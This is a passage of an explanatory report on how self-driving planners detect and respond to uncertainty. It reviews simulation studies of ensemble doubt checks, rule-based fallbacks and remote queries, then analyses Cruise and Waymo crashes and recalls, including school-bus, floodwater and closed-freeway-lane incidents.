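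In another scene, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second, far above the training maximum of 35. Doubt about changing lanes rose above 0.025, while doubt about gentle braking was about 0.015. The truck slowed slightly, let the car pass and then overtook. This response was nearly ideal, but both values were close to the threshold, and a few hand-made scenes cannot establish a collision rate.

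The intersection experiment is closer to the unprotected left turn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020), a simulated car crosses a road where the other vehicles have target speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second and most do not yield. Four times a second, the car chooses to go, give way or follow one of up to four vehicles. The doubt about its choices averaged 0.04 after training and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. Above that, the car gives way, with harder and more abrupt braking than usual.

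The test raised the other vehicles' speed to as much as 20 metres per second. With a vehicle approaching at that speed, both the ensemble and a single-network agent gave the highest value to crossing first, which would have caused a collision. A vehicle 48 metres from the crossing point arrives in 4 seconds at 12 metres per second, but in 2.4 seconds at 20. If the car needs 3 seconds to clear the crossing, it can safely go ahead of the slower vehicle but not the faster one. The networks received the vehicle's speed as an input, but they had not been trained on speeds that high.

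With the doubt check switched on, the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold for every action just as the car approached the last point where it could still stop, so the car braked and avoided the collision. Hoel and colleagues report that the check prevented all collisions in their 100 test drives with familiar traffic and most collisions with faster traffic. The check also triggered braking more often as the traffic got faster.

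These are good results for a simple method, though 100 drives without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The researchers also chose the threshold using test drives of the same kind. They counted how often the car used the fallback but not how much time this lost. The fallback can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, about the most tyres can deliver on a dry road, so on a wet road the alarm would have to come earlier.

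It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from recognising unfamiliar traffic. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and a collision brings a penalty of 1, so a risky action can have an average value close to zero. If the ten values have a standard deviation of 0.04, the doubt is 0.05 when their average is 0.8, but 0.4 when their average is 0.1. The check therefore also reacts to actions to which the networks consistently give low values. A test using the standard deviation alone would separate the two effects.

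### Planning for the most pessimistic model

Braking is a crude response when a better path exists. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement to choose the path itself. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several models to estimate how likely a human driver would be to take a path $y$ in scene $x$. It then searches for the path whose lowest score is highest:

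$$y^* = \arg\max_y \,\min_k\, \log q_k(y \mid x).$$

The following invented scores for a left turn show the effect.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 |
| Wait | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The planner goes if it averages the scores and waits if it plans for the most pessimistic model. But if the third model made the same mistake as the others and also gave "go now" a score of −1, the planner would go under either rule.

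Filos and colleagues tested this in closed loop on CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar scenes they built in the driving simulator CARLA. The models learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, which had no roundabouts, hills or turns at unusual angles. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
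| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic of several models | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of several models | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic of several models | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Averaging the models worked about as well as using the most pessimistic one, so most of the benefit seems to come from using several models rather than from pessimism. Using the most optimistic model was disastrous in roundabouts, which suggests that individual models sometimes score terrible paths very highly in unfamiliar scenes.

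The pessimistic planner still failed in 58% of the roundabout drives. Its infraction rate there was about 30% lower than the single model's, but both rates varied too much between trials for this difference to mean much. Choosing more cautiously among candidate plans cannot help if none of them is good.

For such cases, Filos and colleagues added a second response. When the variance between the models' scores exceeds a threshold, the car hands control to an expert, records what the expert does and updates the models. Success in the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations. The variance also gave useful warning four seconds before crashes, whereas the single model's likelihood did not. However, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which can take over instantly. A human who has stopped watching the road needs part of those four seconds to understand the scene. The researchers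 also note that updating the models during use can make them forget what they learned earlier.

A planner can apply the same pessimism to its forecasts of other road users. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, did this for an unprotected left turn in CARLA. Up to ten prediction models forecast the other vehicles' motion, and the planner rejected any path that would cause a collision under at least one forecast. In one case, a vehicle that had just turned right unexpectedly turned left. A single model failed to predict the left turn, but the range of forecasts from several models covered it.

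| Prediction models | Plans that led to a collision | Average planned speed | Average planned speed, common situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 0.77% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
| 5 | 0.39% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 0.35% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

In this table, using ten models cut dangerous plans by about four-fifths and planned speed by 18%. Speed fell by less than 2% in the most common situations, so the planner slowed down mainly where data were scarce. Adding a second model removed 60% of the dangerous plans and reduced speed by 3%. Going from five models to ten slowed the car by another 5% with almost no gain in safety.

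These are percentages of plans, though, and a single drive involves many plans. Zhou and colleagues also tested the planner on reconstructions of situations the prediction models had learned from. Some of these situations were rare, but none was new to the models, so they might agree on a wrong forecast more often at an unfamiliar junction.

### Handing over to a rule-based planner

A third response to doubt is to let a different kind of planner drive. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that turns left at a T-junction without traffic lights, again in CARLA. One planner uses reinforcement learning. The other follows hand-written rules, assumes that other vehicles move in simple ways, and brakes if every path looks unsafe.

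Ten networks each estimate the value of the two planners' proposed actions. The learned action goes ahead only if its average value is at least as high as the other action's, enough of the networks individually give it the higher value, and both actions appear often enough in training data from similar situations. The last condition is a simple input check.

The car attempted the turn 1,000 times in each test. Colliding or standing still for five seconds counted as a failure, so a car could not score well by refusing to move. The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as training progressed. It did better than the rule-based planner at every stage, whereas the learned planner alone did worse than the rule-based planner until about 120,000 of the 300,000 training steps. The results do not separate collisions from stalls, so the 5.2% of attempts that still failed could be mostly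 collisions or mostly stalls.

In one drive, the learned planner was about to accelerate into the path of another vehicle, a situation it had not been trained on. Disagreement between the networks had almost quadrupled within 0.2 seconds. The rules made the car brake almost to a standstill. Within another half a second the learned planner was driving again, and it completed the turn, so a brief intervention like this disrupts the drive very little.

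Demanding too much certainty made the system worse. Success fell as the share of networks required to support the learned planner rose above about 40%. At 100%, the rules always controlled the car. Requiring much more experience before trusting the learned planner could also lower success.

Counting experience nevertheless added information that disagreement between the networks did not provide. In three example situations, the variance between the networks was 0.005 after 431 training updates, 0.013 after a few dozen and 0.017 after none. That is a small difference between ample experience and none. Success was lower without the counting condition, which supports using an input check alongside an ensemble.

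Zhou and colleagues describe the rules as a lower bound on performance, but the same ten networks score both planners, so if most of them overrate a dangerous action, the system will take it. The bound held in these tests, which show that a doubt signal can protect a half-trained planner. But the car trained and drove at the same junction, so the tests don't measure how well the signal works somewhere new.

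*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) tested a gradual handover from a learned planner to a rule-based one in new cities. Both planners distribute votes among the same candidate paths. The rule-based planner has a fixed number of votes, while the learned planner gets more votes the more familiar the scene looks to a flow model similar to *REDOUBT*'s. Suppose the rules always give 10 votes to going and 90 to waiting. In a familiar scene, the learned planner might add 900 votes for going and 100 for waiting, so going wins with 83%. In an unfamiliar scene, it might be just as confident but add only 9 votes for going and 1 for waiting, so going gets 17%.

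The planners were trained on nuPlan recordings from Boston or Singapore. The table gives the share of three-second plans that would have hit another road user in the recording.

| Trained in | Tested in | Learned planner | Rules | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.76% | 1.12% | 0.74% |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.59% | 0.36% | 0.34% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.39% | 0.36% | 0.29% |
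| Singapore | Boston | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.90% |

In Singapore, relying on the rule-based planner greatly helped a learned planner trained in Boston. In Boston, the rule-based planner collided more often than the learned planner, even when the learned planner had not been trained on that city. Patrikar and colleagues traced the problem to the rules' assumption that other vehicles keep a constant speed. In one example, the rule-based planner moved off too slowly and a vehicle hit it from behind. Some of these collisions may be artefacts, because the other vehicles replay recorded driving and cannot brake for a slow car, but the assumption would also be dangerous on a real road.

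RuleFuser did better than either planner alone in every row, probably because the two make different mistakes. It also did better than mixing them in fixed proportions, so measuring familiarity was useful. But the measure worked unevenly. The learned planner's votes fell by two-thirds when it moved from Boston to Singapore, but by only a fifth in the opposite direction.

The mixture also increased the distance between the chosen path and the human driver's in familiar places. For a planner trained in Boston, the average distance there rose from 0.41 to 0.70 metres. This needn't mean worse driving, but the test was open-loop and did not measure progress, so some of the extra safety may have come from driving timidly.

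### Making an undecided planner decide

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) responds to doubt by changing the planner while it drives. It starts with Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 fixed paths. Hydra-MDP learned to score partly from simulated ratings for collisions, road departures, progress and comfort, so its scores reflect more than how likely a human driver would be to take each path.

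Centaur samples 100 paths and sorts them into five groups: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group, converts the totals into shares and calculates their entropy, which Sima and colleagues call cluster entropy. Grouping prevents many nearly identical paths from looking like many different options. Centaur then uses the previous four frames to make one small training adjustment that lowers the entropy. At a roundabout, Hydra-MDP had chosen a path to the left that scored highly even though its neighbours scored badly. The adjustment shifted the scores towards the right, where most paths were good, and the new choice avoided a collision.

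The researchers compared this with a more common response, switching to a cautious path whenever the car's doubt is high. They used NAVSIM, which scores a four-second plan out of 100 in open loop.

| Response to doubt | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Switch to a cautious path | 99.7 | 8.2 | 64.2 |
| Adjust the planner | 99.5 | 85.9 | 92.6 |

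Both responses avoided most of the collisions, but switching to a cautious path almost stopped the car, reducing its average progress to 8. This strongly favors Centaur, though the comparison is probably unfair to the cautious path. In a separate test, cluster entropy caught 62.8% of failures with an accuracy of 73.6%. Since failures made up 15.6% of the cases, cluster entropy must have raised an alarm in about 30% of all cases. Even if the car stood still after every alarm, its average progress would be about 60. For progress to fall to 8, the cautious path must have taken over in roughly nine of ten cases.

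The failure test is hard to reconcile with the main results. It defines a failure as an overall score of zero, but if 15.6% of cases scored zero, the average could be at most 84.4, and the main results give 90.3. The two tests may have used different cases or thresholds. Either way, an alarm that goes off almost all the time would make any cautious fallback look useless.

Centaur's main weakness is that it uses only the planner's output. If Hydra-MDP gave "slight left" 96% and each of the other four directions 1%, the entropy would be 0.22, well below the alarm threshold of 0.8. The adjustment would then push the planner further towards the left, whether or not that was right. Sima and colleagues show such a case, in which the adjustment raised the scores of better paths but could not overcome a confident mistake. Even a 50–50 split between two directions would not raise an alarm, because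 its entropy is only 0.69.

The groups also separate plans by direction but not by timing. At an unprotected left turn, the important choice is whether to go now or wait. A quick turn and a slow one could fall into the same group, so doubt about the gap in traffic would not raise the entropy. In 28 unprotected left turns, Centaur scored 73.6, compared with 64.9 for Hydra-MDP and 94.3 for human drivers. In 11 scenes where the car had to yield, such as to pedestrians, its score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the concern that Centaur is better at choosing a direction than at deciding when to wait.

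Lowering the entropy also removes evidence of doubt. An output-only check that runs after the adjustment would measure higher confidence, even though the car has no new information about the scene. Engineers who combine the check with the adjustment should measure doubt before adjusting the planner.

### Asking for help only when the answer matters

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGMA, a system in which a fast onboard planner can query a large remote model about something it does not recognise. The remote model is slow, so querying it whenever the planner is uncertain would waste time. For example, the planner may be very uncertain about an object on the far pavement that makes no difference to the car's path.

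SIGMA samples plausible versions of the scene and plans a path for each. If $J_{\text{now}}$ is the planning cost in the car's present, cautious view of the scene and $J_{\text{resolved}}$ the cost in one of the sampled versions, the expected planning gain is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_{\text{now}} - J_{\text{resolved}}}{J_{\text{now}}}\right].$$

Suppose an unknown object forces a detour with a cost of 10. In half of the plausible versions of the scene, the object is far enough to the side for the car to stay in its lane, at a cost of 6. In the rest, the detour is still necessary. The expected gain is then 0.2, compared with zero for the object on the far pavement. SIGMA subtracts a penalty for the call and the expected delay, and makes the call only if enough gain remains and the answer should arrive in time.

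In closed-loop tests in CARLA, Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA with asking at fixed intervals. SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary calls, completed over 6% more drives and finished up to 26% sooner among moving obstacles. Responding to doubt made the car faster here because the answers often showed that its caution was unnecessary.

But the formula is much better at finding needless caution than hidden danger. Suppose the lane looks clear and the planned path has a cost of 5, but there is a 10% chance that an object sticks out into the lane, in which case the best path would have a cost of 8. The gain is −0.6 if the object is there and zero otherwise, or −0.06 on average, so the car does not ask. Yet if the object is there, the car's present path would hit it. A full calculation would compare the cost of keeping the present path with the cost of the best path in each version of the scene.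 The possible crash would then make the question very valuable.

SIGMA reduces this problem by enlarging every detected object to allow for errors in its position. This does not help with a missing green arrow, which is not an object with an uncertain position. The missing arrow would produce no alternative scenes, and so would not prompt a query to the remote model. The system also assumes that the remote model's answers are reliable if they arrive in time, but that assumption is least certain in scenes unfamiliar to the car.

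### When the fallback is the dangerous choice

Most of these systems check the planner's action but use the fallback without checking it. In the intersection study by Hoel and colleagues, the doubt exceeded the threshold for every action, including giving way, when the fast vehicle approached. The car gave way anyway, which was right because it had not yet reached the crossing. A few metres further on, the same rule would have stopped it in front of the approaching vehicle.

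A rough calculation shows how much the risk of stopping matters. If 2% of drives ended in a collision, about one in 31 alarms at *REDOUBT*'s most sensitive setting would precede one. Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and stopping prevents 80% of the collisions that the alarm predicts. Stopping at an alarm then prevents, on average, about 2.6 times the harm of a needless stop, so it is worthwhile. But if more than 1.6% of stops cause a collision of their own, stopping does more harm than good. That risk may be negligible behind the stop line, but it could easily be higher halfway through a left turn, where a Cruise robotaxi braked before its 2022 crash in San Francisco.

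The best response to the same alarm therefore depends on where the car is. Before entering the junction, the car can wait, and a false alarm delays it by a few seconds. Once it is in the path of oncoming traffic, clearing the junction may be safer than stopping, even if the planner should never have started the turn. A system could choose by estimating the risks of the fallback and the planned path in the same way, then taking the less risky option. None of these experiments varied the timing of the alarm to find when braking stops being the safer option.

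## What crashes and recalls on public roads show

Simulated cars that braked when in doubt mostly avoided the collision, but on June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car on a public road braked hard partway through an unprotected left turn, and an oncoming car hit it. Cruise describes the crash in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). Companies file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when they recall vehicles, even if the recall is only a software update.

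Crash and recall reports are among the best public evidence of how driverless cars fail in rare scenes, but the companies write them and decide how much to explain. Readers often can't tell whether the planner confidently chose a bad path or the car misperceived its surroundings.

### A hard stop in the middle of a left turn

The oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner then braked to avoid a head-on collision. The oncoming car left its lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

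The software had detected the other car, so the mistake was in the forecast. The car's lane made a right turn likely, but at 40 mph the driver would have had to brake hard first. Taking a corner with a radius of 15 metres at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. A good forecast would therefore have kept some probability on the car going straight.

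The crash is a better example of a fallback that went wrong than of an overconfident planner. Cruise doesn't report the probability its software gave to either outcome, or which path the ordinary planner preferred, so it is unclear whether the planner was overconfident. If a runtime check had raised an alarm, the usual response would have been to brake, which the car did anyway.

According to Cruise, police put most of the blame on the other driver for speeding in a turn-only lane. Cruise argues that its car chose the smaller of two risks, given the information it had. But the company says its updated software would have found a path that avoided the collision, so a better decision was possible.

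Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If the turns were independent, this count is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 26,000. The count covers only incidents like this one, so it doesn't give the overall crash rate for these turns.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

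Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this kind of behaviour to a conflict between stopping for school buses and trying not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

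These cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so their software had detected it. The software then misjudged another vehicle's intent and prioritized the wrong goal. This looks more like a planning error than a perception failure, but Waymo gives no figure for the software's confidence.

The school buses may have been familiar too. They had not changed, and the behaviour appeared because the software had. An input check that looks for scenes unlike the training data could easily have passed these scenes.

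On January 12, 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. The findings are preliminary, but they don't fit the pattern of a confident planner that no check stopped, because the car responded to uncertainty by requesting help. Systems that query a remote human or model need some way to handle a wrong answer.

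### Did the school-bus fix work?

More incidents followed the fix. Education Week (2026) reports one in Austin on December 19, when a Waymo car passed a bus as a child prepared to cross the street. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on March 25, 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully solved the problem.

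NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is confidential in the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

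The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two faulty months and 30 in the following ten. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. The later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the remote worker's wrong answer. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

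### Driving into water that the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on April 4, an incident that the recall report's chronology omits.

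The flood case comes closest to a bad decision after correct perception, but it doesn't show that the planner was confident. Waymo doesn't explain why the car kept going. A planner that rated the water as probably shallow, but not certainly, might also slow down and continue. A fixed rule against stopping on fast roads, where a stopped car might be hit from behind, would produce the same behaviour.

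Waymo's interim remedy for its 3,791 cars was to restrict where and when they drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. Cruise had responded similarly to its crash, temporarily disabling unprotected left turns and shrinking its service area. These restrictions work like an input check that people do in advance, without needing a confidence score. However, someone has to know which kind of scene to exclude, and the restrictions don't help a car that encounters floodwater anyway.

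### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall involved freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to recognition failures. For the Bay Area events, it writes that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the closure but entered it to avoid something else, the planner ranked its options badly. If the car did not recognise the closure, the planner may have made a reasonable choice from a wrong description of the road. Waymo's "and/or" does not show how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

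In June, Waymo installed the remedy, which improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible response to partial doubt. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 10, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

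California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rivers quotes a spokesperson who called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One recall concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

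Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events, but that is too few events to show that entering closed lanes is safe. If each event had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, a chance of about 24% would still be compatible with no collisions in 11 events.

### People the car could not see

The other November recall came after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

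The car's software may have lost the instruction once the officer was out of sight, which would be a failure to keep track of the scene, or it may have retained the instruction and still planned to go, which would be a planning error. The news report does not establish which happened.

In another collision, a Waymo car struck a child it could not detect in time. The crash happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, and caused minor injuries. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, according to early NTSB findings reported in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

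A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.2 metres from 10 mph, not counting reaction time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby. Even in familiar school traffic, a planner may put too little weight on the chance that a child will appear from behind a parked car.

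### How Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than this list of failures suggests. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers). In December 2025 it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

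Both figures come from Waymo, and both depend on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Waymo decides where its cars drive and now keeps them off freeways and some flood-prone roads, so a fair comparison needs people driving on similar roads in similar weather. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable, but small differences in how police reports and robotaxi sensors record minor crashes could still distort the results. These differences should matter less for serious crashes, which are harder to overlook.

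A good average, even a fair one, doesn't show that a planner is safe in unfamiliar scenes, because it could hide poor performance in rare ones. As an invented example, suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 serious crashes, one of them in a construction zone, while robotaxis have five, three of them in construction zones. The robotaxis would have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but three times as many in construction zones.

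Failures can also cluster because the cars share software. Seven Waymo cars entered closed Bay Area lanes on the same day. Unlike human drivers, all the cars in a fleet can acquire the same fault overnight through an update, so the fleet's past crash rate may be a poor guide to the days after a new release.

How bad Waymo's school bus violations look depends on which numbers are compared. Education Week cites an estimate from school transport officials that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this is roughly one violation every 76,000 miles. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation. At the human rate, they would have committed about 26 violations a week, but Waymo knew of only 12 citations in seven weeks from the faulty behaviour.

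That comparison is biased in Waymo's favour, because citations count only penalised violations, while the human figure is a survey-based estimate of all violations. Miles are also a poor basis for comparison, since many trips never pass a stopped school bus. But human drivers are not a high standard. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

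### What the logs would need to show

The public filings on these cases don't report how confident the planner was when it made its decision, whether a runtime check was running, or whether the check raised an alarm. The planners may not even rank candidate trajectories with softmax probabilities. The filings therefore show that driverless cars fail in rare scenes, but not that an output-only check passed the failures as safe.

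In a 2025 letter about the school-bus incidents, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo for some of the missing information. It requested video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go. It also requested an explanation of each decision that led to a collision or possible violation, the time of the car's request for remote help, and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered.

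The letter's requests do not specifically include confidence scores or the paths the planner rejected, although Waymo might include them in its explanations. The table lists the records that would help most in each case.

| Case | Records that would help to explain it |
|---|---|
| Cruise left turn | Probabilities that the oncoming car would turn or go straight, and the ordinary planner's preferred path |
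| School buses, autumn 2025 | Estimated chance that the car was blocking the bus, and the scores for waiting and driving on |
| Floodwater | Estimated depth and its uncertainty, and the scores for stopping and continuing |
| Closed freeway lanes | Whether the car had classified the lane as closed before entering it, and what other hazard it was avoiding |
| Officer directing traffic | Whether the car still had the officer's last instruction in memory when it moved |

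A direct test of runtime checks would also require logs of each check's output, its alarm threshold, a measure of how familiar the scene was, and the software version. The logs should cover the seconds before the mistake, because an alarm that sounds after the car has entered a flooded road is too late to help.

Investigators would need to measure the planner's confidence in ordinary encounters as well as in failures to judge whether it was overconfident and whether a confidence check could catch its mistakes. Suppose it was at least 95% confident in 18 of 20 illegal school-bus passings. If it was also that confident at 9,000 of 10,000 stops that it handled correctly, the share is 90% in both groups, and a check with a 95% threshold could not separate them. If it was that confident at only 1,000 of the correct stops, or 10%, high confidence would be a warning sign.

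Companies may be able to recover some of this data even if the cars never logged it, by feeding stored sensor recordings through the software version that was driving at the time and recording its scores. This would work best up to the first bad decision. After that, engineers would need a closed-loop simulation.
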